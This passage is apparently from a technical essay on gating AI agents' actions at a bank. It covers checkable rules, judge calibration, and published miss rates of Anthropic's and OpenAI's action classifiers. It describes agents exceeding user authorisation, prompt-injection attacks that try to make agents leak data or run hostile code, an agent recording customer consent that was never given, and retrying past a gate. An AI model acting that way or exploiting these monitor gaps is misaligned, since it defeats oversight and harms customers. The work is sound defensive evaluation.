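Despite the low kappa, 39 of the 41 predicates on GPT-4o's list are also on Llama's. The lists differ so much in length that kappa could not have exceeded about 0.23. So the two models mostly agree about which predicates are the best candidates for a check but differ in how strict they are. Rhodes acknowledges that four of the six pairs come similarly close to their maximum kappa.

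A bank could correct for a model's strictness if it stayed the same from one set of rules to another. It didn't:

| Model | Over-claimed, regulation | Under-claimed, regulation | Over-claimed, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Of the four models, GPT-4o was the most reluctant to label regulation checkable, but it most often labelled the credit agent's rules checkable when they needed judgement. All four models made this mistake more often on the credit agent's rules than on regulation. Rhodes later added a small model trained to reason before answering, and it wrongly labelled as checkable 92% of the credit agent's rules that needed judgement.

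Keeping only the predicates that all four models label checkable helps if the models make different mistakes. On regulation, 32 of the 33 unanimous labels were right (97%), although these labels covered only about a fifth of the predicates that a program could check. On the credit agent's rules, 34 of the 41 unanimous labels were right (83%), because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

The drop from 97% to 83% depends on how Rhodes counts mixed cases. The credit agent's records list a grading method for each of the 73 predicates, and for 20 of them it is "both", presumably meaning partly by code and partly by a judge. Rhodes counts these 20 as needing judgement, which is reasonable, since a violation may lie in the part that code cannot check. If they counted as checkable, only four predicates would need judgement. Claude Opus wrongly labelled only one of those four as checkable,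 so at most one of the 41 unanimous labels could be wrong, and the drop would disappear. So at least six of the seven shared mistakes are mixed cases. A bank could avoid many of these mistakes by splitting each mixed rule into its checkable and uncheckable parts before anyone labels it.

### The consent field

Rhodes suggests that agents' rules seem more checkable than they are because they name database fields. For example, one rule forbids the credit agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to "true" without explicit consent. The agent itself writes that field, so a check that reads it will pass even if the agent has recorded consent that the customer never gave. Rhodes therefore allows a check to use only attested fields, which the agent cannot write, and sends any predicate that needs another kind of field to a judge.

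The bank could make this rule checkable by changing how it obtains consent. Hong and colleagues recommend using an ordinary program, not the language model, to get the user's confirmation of an important action. If the bank's website shows the request and records the customer's click, the gate can check for that record. The click would not show that the customer understood what she agreed to.

### Longer instructions

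Models might disagree only because their instructions were vague. Rhodes tested this with longer instructions that added a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Rhodes decided beforehand that a fall in disagreement of more than five percentage points would support this explanation. The share of predicates without a unanimous label fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA, but stayed at 33% for the credit agent's rules.

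The new agreement was often wrong. On 71 regulatory predicates, the longer instructions turned a split into a unanimous label, and 58% of these labels were correct, compared with 49% for a majority vote under the original instructions. Labelling all 71 "checkable" would have been right about 75% of the time. Nearly all the new errors were under-claims. With eight different worked examples, all correct, the unanimous labels that replaced splits were right 76% of the time, though on a set of predicates that only partly overlapped with the first. A bank that writes detailed sorting instructions would have no obvious way to tell which kind of examples it had chosen.

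### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's remedy is a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate then verify". It uses the models' labels only to decide which predicates to try first:

1. Four models label each predicate. COVER starts with those that all four label checkable and tries others if the budget allows.
2. A model writes a check, which consists of named facts to read from the record and a fixed rule that code applies to them.
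3. COVER rejects a check that merely hands back the original question. For "the disclosure is adequate", this would be a check that reads a single fact called "disclosure is adequate".
4. It tests whether the facts come from attested fields.
5. It changes the facts to see whether the check's result ever changes. A check that always passes is useless.
6. It rewords the record without altering its meaning and tests whether the result stays the same.
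7. If the check passes all these tests, the gate uses it from then on. Otherwise a judge handles the predicate.

Rhodes first tried a simpler test, which accepted a check if its results matched a model judge's verdicts on new cases. It accepted checks for 43 of 173 AI Act predicates, and 79% of those 43 predicates were checkable. But for 16 of them, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a check could match it without examining anything. Of the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all predicates on which the verdicts varied. The test failed because a check and a judge can agree by making the same mistake.

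COVER's results are modest. Rhodes tried it on the credit agent's 73 predicates, using 36 invented records of the agent's actions. It accepted 20 predicates, of which 17 (85%) were checkable. Accepting every predicate that all four models labelled checkable had yielded 41, of which 83% were checkable. COVER rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had unanimously mislabelled as checkable, but it accepted far fewer checkable ones. On the half of the data that Rhodes had not used to choose the settings, COVER was right on nine of ten predicates and unanimity on 17 of 19. These samples are too small to show that COVER is more precise. Rhodes reports that COVER missed the goal of beating unanimity's precision while automating about as many checks.

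A check can also pass every test but cover only part of its rule. One of the credit agent's obligations has three clauses, and the check a model wrote for it covers only one. Deciding whether a check captures the whole rule would again require judgement.

Rhodes also asked a model to extract each fact five times, expecting its answers to vary more for predicates that need judgement. But the variation distinguished these from checkable predicates no better than chance. For example, checking that the agent had not given advice on restructuring a debt requires judging what counts as such advice, yet the model gave the same answer every time. The test covered only 20 predicates, and Rhodes notes that the model's answers may vary little in this format.

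The study has other weaknesses. A language model assigned the "correct" labels for the AI Act and FINRA, so the error rates on regulation measure disagreement with another model. The over-claiming rates for the credit agent are based on 24 predicates from one system. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the added reasoning model was small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. Rhodes is the sole author and works for Confidential Core AI, a company in this field, though the paper reports several results that count against its own method.

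### Would people agree?

People might disagree about these rules as much as the models do. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions*, Massey, Smith and colleagues asked 32 graduate students in software engineering whether 31 requirements for a medical records system satisfied a section of US health privacy law. The students showed little consensus and often disagreed with the experts. In a training example, the law requires a unique name or number for each user, and the software lets users change their ID as long as it remains unique. A user could then take an ID that someone else has given up, and the access log would show two people as one, even though the software seems to comply.

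The students were beginners, and they were judging compliance, not whether a program could check it. The experts were three of the paper's authors. But Ben Green and colleagues found similar trouble among professionals. They concluded, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), that the divide between computer science and law leads to errors and distortions of policy when people from the two fields turn law into software.

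Rhodes replies that real ambiguity would make models hedge, whereas these models gave confident and opposite answers. This is weak evidence against ambiguity, because the instructions forbade hedging. Two people who agree on which cases are borderline but differ in strictness would also tend to lean in opposite directions.

Rhodes's rewording test provides better evidence. When a fixed template changed the wording of a predicate but not its meaning, GPT-4o reversed its label on 44% of the contested predicates and 7% of the clear ones. Claude Opus did so on 33% and 5%. A careful person would probably not change her mind so often over wording. But Claude Sonnet was almost as stable on contested predicates as on clear ones, and Llama was slightly more stable on the contested ones.

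Only one person labelled any of the material, so the study cannot show how much people would disagree. That person sorted 53 FINRA rules and found 20 of them checkable. Against these labels, all four models under-claimed far more than they over-claimed, so the split in their errors on regulation did not recur. Rhodes attributes this to labelling whole rules instead of separate predicates, since a whole rule is checkable only if all its parts are. Rhodes also concedes that some predicates have no correct label, and argues that a single model's confident answer is meaningless in those cases.

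Disagreement among people is easier to manage if they sort the predicates before the agent starts work. According to Rhodes, whether a predicate needs judgement depends on the predicate, not the case, so the bank can sort each one once and keep the answer until the wording or the available records change. It would then not have to sort every predicate again for every action, which Rhodes worries would happen too fast for anyone to review. Rhodes estimates that the regulations for one firm may contain thousands of requirements, which is a lot of work but feasible. If two reviewers cannot agree whether a program could settle a requirement, the bank can send it to a judge. It may then pay for some unnecessary model calls, but it will not record compliance that nobody assessed.

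## What a fallible judge at the boundary can guarantee

The bank has no exact check for its ban on misleading letters, so its gate has to rely on a judge. Such a judge usually returns a score. Ray, for example, asks language models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an action is to violate a policy. The gate then blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold the bank chose.

This gate can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it stops:

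miss rate = P(allow | violating)

false-block rate = P(block | compliant)

A lower threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. As with soundness and transparency, it is easy to keep one rate low by ignoring the other, so neither is very informative alone.

### The best trade-off for the information available

Suppose the judge sorts the bank's letters into four bands, and the bank knows from past cases how often misleading and acceptable letters fall into each:

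| Score band | Misleading letters | Acceptable letters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| High | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Low | 15% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Very low | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

If the gate blocks only the top band, it misses 50% of misleading letters and blocks 5% of acceptable ones. Blocking the top two bands changes these rates to 20% and 15%, and blocking the top three changes them to 5% and 40%. Each band's ratio is the number of percentage points by which blocking it reduces misses for each point of false blocks it adds, so the gate should block bands in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other rule has a lower miss rate at the same false-block rate. To get a miss rate of exactly 10%, the gate would block the top two bands and a random two-thirds of the third, with a false-block rate of about 32%.

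Ray's Theorem 2 applies this result to gates. For any fixed set of information available before the action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, which no rule or combination of judges can beat using the same information. If a misleading letter and an acceptable one look identical in everything the gate receives, the gate has to treat them alike. A better judge helps only until it uses everything in the record that distinguishes misleading letters from acceptable ones. After that, the bank has to supply new information, such as the customer's earlier messages. New information cannot worsen the best possible trade-off, because a rule can ignore it.

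Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and the same text. In one, the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it. In the other, it came from material the agent had read, which had no such authority. A judge that reads only the action cannot tell the two apart, so it would pick out the unauthorised call half the time. When Ray included the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) picked out the unauthorised call 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Smaller models made little or no use of the source, with a 3-billion-parameter model scoring 56% and a half-billion-parameter model scoring 50%.

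Extra information can even make a particular judge worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces permission prompts in the company's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. When Anthropic added these, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The company suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's account to influence the decision. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

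### Long tasks and rare harms

A low miss rate can still give poor protection over a long task. Suppose an agent attempts 20 violating steps, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. Reducing that to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26% per step.

Most agents will break rules less often than that. If each step has a 10% chance of being a violation, the probability that at least one gets through in 20 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^20, or about 9.5%.

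Both calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the 20 violating steps are near copies of each other, the judge may catch all of them or none, and the overall risk stays at 5%. If its mistakes never coincided, the risk would reach 100%. The bank is unlikely to know where in this range its judge falls.

When harmful actions are rare, most blocked actions are harmless, even with a good judge. Suppose the bank's agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the judge has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%. On average:

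| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10 | 99,990 |
| Blocked | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Allowed | 0.5 | about 98,990 |

Only 9.5 of roughly 1,009 blocked actions (0.94%) are harmful. If the gate sends every blocked action to a loan officer, she has to review about 106 for each harmful one. Reviewers quickly get used to approving requests, so she may well approve the harmful one too. A judge that caught every harmful action would raise the harmful share only to 0.99%, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

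### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a set limit. It works for any judge, good or bad, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The bank would proceed as follows:

1. Collect actions known to violate the rule, for example 99 misleading letters.
2. Have the judge score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
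3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, say 5%.
4. Multiply this rate by the number of letters plus one, and round down. Here that gives 100 × 0.05 = 5.
5. Use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, and block every letter that scores at least that much.

Counting the next misleading letter, the bank has 100. If the new one resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it is among the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 100.

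Ray's Theorem 4 extends this to a task with several steps. If the bank wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through in 20 steps, it can calibrate each step to 5%/20, or 0.25%. The steps need not be independent, because the chance that a violation gets through on at least one step is never more than the sum of the chances for each step. But the bank would need at least 399 known violations to calibrate to 0.25%. It could instead calibrate on whole recorded tasks, which avoids dividing by 20 but requires future tasks as a whole to resemble the recorded ones.

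The guarantee holds only on average, over the calibration samples the bank might have drawn and the cases that follow. The threshold set from any one sample may miss more than 5% of violations. The gate may also miss most violations of some rare kind while staying under 5% overall. The method does not limit false blocks.

That last gap explains why calibration can end by blocking everything. With fewer than 19 known violations and a 5% limit, step 4 gives zero, so there is no score to use and the procedure sets the threshold below every possible score. The guarantee still holds because the gate blocks every violation along with everything else. A weak judge can have nearly the same effect even with plenty of data. If some misleading letters score as low as ordinary ones, the threshold must drop to that level, and the gate blocks most ordinary letters too.

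*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a 2026 paper, calculates the minimum share of cases a model must decline to answer to meet a related guarantee. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and its users accept errors in only 10% of the answers it gives, it has to decline at least 22% of cases. That minimum assumes that the model declines only when it would have been wrong, so a real model would have to decline more.

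Ray tried calibration with 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and models built as safety filters. Each judge scored the same 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker's goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user task 66% to 86% of the time. The judges received only a line or so of instructions, without the tool call or its history, so the results do not show how well they would do with a full record.

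With a 5% limit, all 23 judges blocked everything. Ray used half the items for calibration, which left fewer than 19 violations. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a 20% limit, it missed about 14%, although the true figure could have been as high as 26%. Ray tested four limits per judge, or 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them and was within its limit with statistical confidence in 26. In the other 42, the observed miss rate was within the limit, but there was too little data to be sure.

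A calibrated judge does not always block this many compliant calls. On an easier set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model calibrated to a 10% limit blocked only 3% of the compliant ones. A judge made for a different purpose may do much worse. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in the easier set and 46% of the AgentDojo attacks.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

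All of this depends on new violations resembling the ones used for calibration, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. At the bank, a new loan product or a new model behind the agent could suddenly make them differ. The 2026 paper on declining to answer tested this with models that extract data and answer questions. When a threshold calibrated on one dataset was applied to another, the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 cases.

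The guarantee can still hold when the setting changes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated a gate for agents' tool calls on three of AgentDojo's four settings and tested it on the fourth, which has different tools. The gate stayed within its 2% limit in all 24 conditions. But when the attacks changed form, an old threshold exceeded its limit, with a violation rate of up to 60%. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate back under the limit, but a bank can do that only once it has examples of them.

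Altered input can also raise the miss rate. By Ray's Theorem 5, if the increase is at most η per step, the limit on unsafe tasks of H steps rises from δ to δ + Hη. With a 5% limit, 20 steps and an η of 2%, the limit becomes 45%. The bank could compensate by calibrating more strictly if it knew η, but Ray knows of no method that establishes a reliable maximum for changes in wording.

### Why past logs do not predict a gate's performance

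If the gate refuses an agent's letter, the agent may write a more honest one, give up, or make the same misleading offer by text message. Logs from before the gate existed contain none of these reactions.

Ray gives an example of two agents with identical past logs. Half of each agent's first proposals are violations, the second proposal is always harmless if the first is allowed, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. The bank will not tolerate any violation, so the gate has to block every first proposal. After a block, the first agent always proposes something harmless, which the gate can allow. The second agent proposes another violation half the time, so the gate has to block again. On average, the gate blocks half a compliant proposal per task with the first agent and one with the second. No analysis of the old logs and the judge's scores could have revealed which agent the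 bank had.

If the bank had a complete model of how its agent reacts to being blocked, it could calculate the best policy for the gate. Ray's Theorem 3 shows how to do this when the number of possible situations is finite. The best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. In Ray's small example, the agent tries once more after a block. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low. With a 5% limit on unsafe tasks, the best gate blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per task. A gate that keeps no record of its blocks stops 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold stops 1.14. A bank is unlikely to have such a model, so in practice it has to run the agent with the gate in place.

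Ray did this with an agent built on a 7-billion model, which worked through tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat systems while attackers tried to divert it. Each condition had 949 episodes, with the same tasks and attacks:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

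The strict gate stopped most of the attacks by stopping most of the agent's work. In the office setting, no attack succeeded in the 560 episodes, with or without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26% to 16%. The lenient gate's improvement may be due to chance.

Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the test with 132 items, at three high thresholds in two of the settings. None of the thresholds significantly reduced successful attacks. In the banking setting, the most restrictive threshold blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9.

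Ray then reran the 389 task-and-attack pairs from the three settings where attacks had worked. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. Ray attributes these 5 to a blocked call leading the agent to take different steps, and treats them as proof that blocking affects later behaviour. That seems too strong, because some outcomes change for reasons unrelated to the gate. Without any gate, the number of successful attacks on the same pairs had dropped from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

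The general point is still hard to doubt, because developers build gates to change what agents do next. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that OpenAI uses for its coding agent, Codex. Each refusal comes with a reason, and in OpenAI's internal use the agent then found an acceptable solution more than half the time.

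### Error rates that developers have published

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage that reasons step by step reviews only what the filter has flagged. The company published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real unauthorised actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
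|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release blocked actions, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent went too far while trying to help. The figure rests on only about nine missed actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

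After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to a person. If an agent made three attempts at a forbidden action and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that accepts the first refusal won't try again.

Better information seems to have helped the classifier catch more attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2%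 of those it had previously caught.

OpenAI's judge missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and 0.7% of those in which planted text was meant to make the agent run hostile code or leak data. The miss rate for planted text rises to 9.8% when deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of these extra misses were not serious, and that their researchers often agreed with the judge.

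OpenAI measured false blocks using requests that its own staff had approved, and the judge accepted 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% are false blocks only if the staff were right to approve them, which is doubtful for people who approve almost everything. The false-block rate also depends on which actions are counted. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the judge reviewed 720 and refused 7, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed but 0.07% of all actions. A bank comparing two products should therefore check which rate each developer has published.

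Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich independently tested Anthropic's system and found far higher error rates, according to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They gave the agent 128 versions of four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project, and varied how precise the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions. The system let through 115 of the 142 it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%).

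These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17% because they come from very different cases. The researchers chose situations where it was hard to tell how far the user's permission went, which is where Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes. They also measured the whole system, including fixed rules that let some actions through without running the classifier. A language model assigned the labels, with some human checking. The gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason to test a judge on the bank's own letters and payments instead of relying on a published rate.

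Developers also accept some misses on purpose. OpenAI says it let its code-review agent miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

### Gates that combine code with a judge

Both companies let fixed rules decide most actions and use the judge for the rest. In Anthropic's system, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the judge's review. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex similarly works freely inside a restricted area, and the judge reviews only requests to go beyond it. This saves money and avoids many false blocks, but the cases left for the judge are likely to be harder than average. A bank that adds rules in front of its judge should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates on the actions that still reach it.

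*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested the two parts separately, on simulated airline bookings. A language model first turns the written policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. The programs check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. The judge answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation, and objects only if it puts the chance of a satisfactory answer at 5% or less. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results on 50 tasks were:

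| Gate | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Judge only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and judge | 72% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50% |

Most of the gain came from code. Code alone and code with a judge differed by only two tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. The last row suggests that a second attempt alone is not enough, but this varied with the agent. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full gate.

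This gate also lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked after two objections, so an agent that keeps trying will succeed, whatever the judge's miss rate. That may be tolerable for a system meant to help agents finish bookings correctly, but the bank could not use this gate to enforce a ban.

The bank could also use two judges and block an action if either objects. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of compliant actions. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1% of violations and block 9.75% of compliant actions. If they always miss the same violations, they still miss 10% together. Rhodes found that models often share mistakes when they sort rules, so two models reading the same letter may well share mistakes here too.

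Like Zabolotnii's gate for coding agents, the airline gate cannot catch violations that no check covers. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 proposed changes to bookings, of which 101 were wrong. Of those 101, 42 failed none of the questions derived from the policy. The airline permitted these changes, but they were not what the customers had asked for.

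## Biased decisions

To calibrate a judge, the bank needs examples of actions it knows broke the rule. Careful readers can pick out misleading letters. Biased refusals are harder to identify, because someone reading one applicant's file usually can't tell how the agent would have treated another applicant. So what the bank can check depends on how it defines bias.

### Group fairness, individual fairness and disparate treatment

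Group fairness compares rates. Suppose the bank sorts its applicants into groups A and B. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the agent to approve the same share of each group. In practice a lender would allow some tolerance κ:

|approved A / applied A − approved B / applied B| ≤ κ

If the agent approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, the approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the agent fails when the largest allowed gap, κ, is below 0.1.

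Other versions of group fairness count only some of the applicants. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) defines two. Equality of opportunity compares groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. This is hard for a lender to check, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Conditional statistical parity compares groups' approval rates among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of a language model's mortgage decisions, makes this kind of comparison between Black and White applicants within each band of credit scores.

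Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. If p(x) is the probability that the agent approves applicant x, the requirement is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every two applicants x and y, where d measures how much they differ for the purposes of a loan. Suppose two applicants differ only by £10 of monthly income, and the bank sets d at 0.01. The agent may then not approve one of them with a probability of 90% and the other with 50%. The formula is exact, but someone has to choose d. Two people who disagree about whether a career break should count against an applicant will choose differently.

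Disparate treatment is a term from US discrimination law for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Courts often have to consider the decision-maker's intent, but the bank can use a narrower working definition for an agent. Let f(x, a) be the decision on an applicant with file x and protected attribute a. There is disparate treatment if f(x, A) ≠ f(x, B), meaning that changing only the attribute changes the decision. Disparate impact is a separate legal term for a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification.

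### Why one refusal does not show bias

For group fairness, the argument that a gate cannot detect bias in a single decision has four steps:

1. Group bias is a difference between rates over many decisions.
2. An unbiased lender could also have refused any given applicant on the same file.
3. A check that reads one record gives the same answer for the same record, whoever made the decision.
4. So no check on one record can separate a biased lender's refusals from an unbiased lender's.

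The second step is the weakest. An unbiased lender could not have produced a record that contains the sentence "refused because of her nationality". A refusal that breaks the bank's own written criteria is also suspicious, although an unbiased lender could have issued it by mistake. The argument therefore holds only for records that contain no admission of bias. Nearly all records from language models seem to fit that description.

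The conclusion still allows for bias to be quite easy to detect from many records. Group fairness is a rule about a set of decisions, like the hyperproperties Clarkson and Schneider describe. Checking individual fairness requires at least one other applicant for comparison. Checking for disparate treatment requires only the same applicant with an attribute changed, which the gate might be able to create itself.

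### Rerunning the decision with the attribute changed

Suppose the agent is about to refuse a loan to an applicant from group B. The gate copies her file, changes her group to A, removes or replaces anything else that reveals her original group, and asks the agent to decide again. If the agent now approves the loan, the gate sends the case to a loan officer. According to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), US enforcement against racial steering in housing has historically relied on a similar comparison, using pairs of testers with similar backgrounds and needs but different protected attributes.

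If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, this test shows whether the case at hand meets the working definition of disparate treatment. If its answers vary, one changed answer proves little. Suppose the agent approves a borderline applicant 70% of the time, whatever her group. Two runs will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The gate would have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers.

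This check needs at least one extra run for every decision, and more if the bank distinguishes several groups. With five ethnic groups and two sexes, each decision needs nine reruns. The bank must also know the attribute it is testing. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about race except for home loans. The bank can vary the applicant's name instead, but names are also associated with social class, so a changed answer may be due to class rather than race.

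In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should be invited to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. Only the application with the White name got a "yes" in 953 of these pairs, and only the one with the Black name did in 443. That difference of 510 pairs made the "yes" rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names.

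So a gate that flagged every changed answer would have caught 443 cases that ran against the overall bias. The two measures can differ by much more. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but its overall gap was only 3 points. The gap was small because about 1,460 of the differences favoured the White name and about 2,180 favoured the Black name. If the differences had been evenly split, the model would have passed a test of demographic parity even though the name changed the answer in 15% of pairs.

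Changing an applicant's group to see whether the decision changes can also miss a disparity, which is a more serious failure for the bank. Suppose 80% of the applicants in the north of a city belong to group A, 80% of those in the south belong to group B, and both areas send the same number of applications. The agent ignores group membership and approves 70% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south. Changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, yet the agent approves 64% of group A (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%) and 46% of group B.

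The gate could change the postcode as well, but a postcode may also carry legitimate information, such as the value of the house that secures the loan. Removing the obvious signs of race does not prevent bias either. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took anonymised résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Language models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. A gate that swapped only names would have missed this bias, because the résumés had no names. It would need a list, made beforehand, of the details the model uses as stand-ins for race. There may be hundreds of these, many of them harmless alone.

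### How many decisions it takes

Since neither one record nor one rerun can reveal the gap between north and south, the bank has to count. Suppose the agent's true approval rates are 60% for group A and 50% for group B. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of decisions it needs from each group is approximately

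n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the bank needs about 390 decisions per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,560 decisions per group, and detecting a gap of one point takes about 39,000. If one in 20 applicants belongs to group B, the bank has to process about 7,800 applications to collect 390 from that group.

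US employment regulators have used a simpler test since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Approval rates of 50% and 60% have a ratio of 0.83, so the agent would pass, even if the bank had ten thousand decisions from each group, enough to practically rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

The rule can also fail a fair agent when there are few decisions. If the agent approves 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio is 0.67. But even when the true approval rate is 50% in both groups, two samples of ten will differ by at least two approvals about half the time. The rule ignores sample size, so the bank should use it alongside a statistical test.

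The ratio also depends on whether you count approvals or refusals. An agent that approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B passes easily, with a ratio of 0.92, although it refuses members of group B five times as often as members of group A.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe a gate for agents that regularly runs a statistical test comparing outcomes for each segment of the population with those for everyone else. They include the test because each decision may look correct while the overall pattern discriminates. They report no measurements of how well it works.

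Marín and Chaudhary also warn that a gate can itself become biased. If it learns what is normal from past cases that include few from one group, it may set stricter thresholds for that group and block more of its cases. It then records those blocks as further anomalies, which seem to justify the strict thresholds. The bank should therefore apply its fairness tests to the gate's refusals as well as the agent's.

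### Tests that may be read after every decision

The figure of 390 applies if the bank decides on a sample size, waits, and tests once. A bank worried about bias will want to test sooner. Suppose it tests each month's new decisions at the 5% level and raises the alarm at the first significant result. If the agent is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

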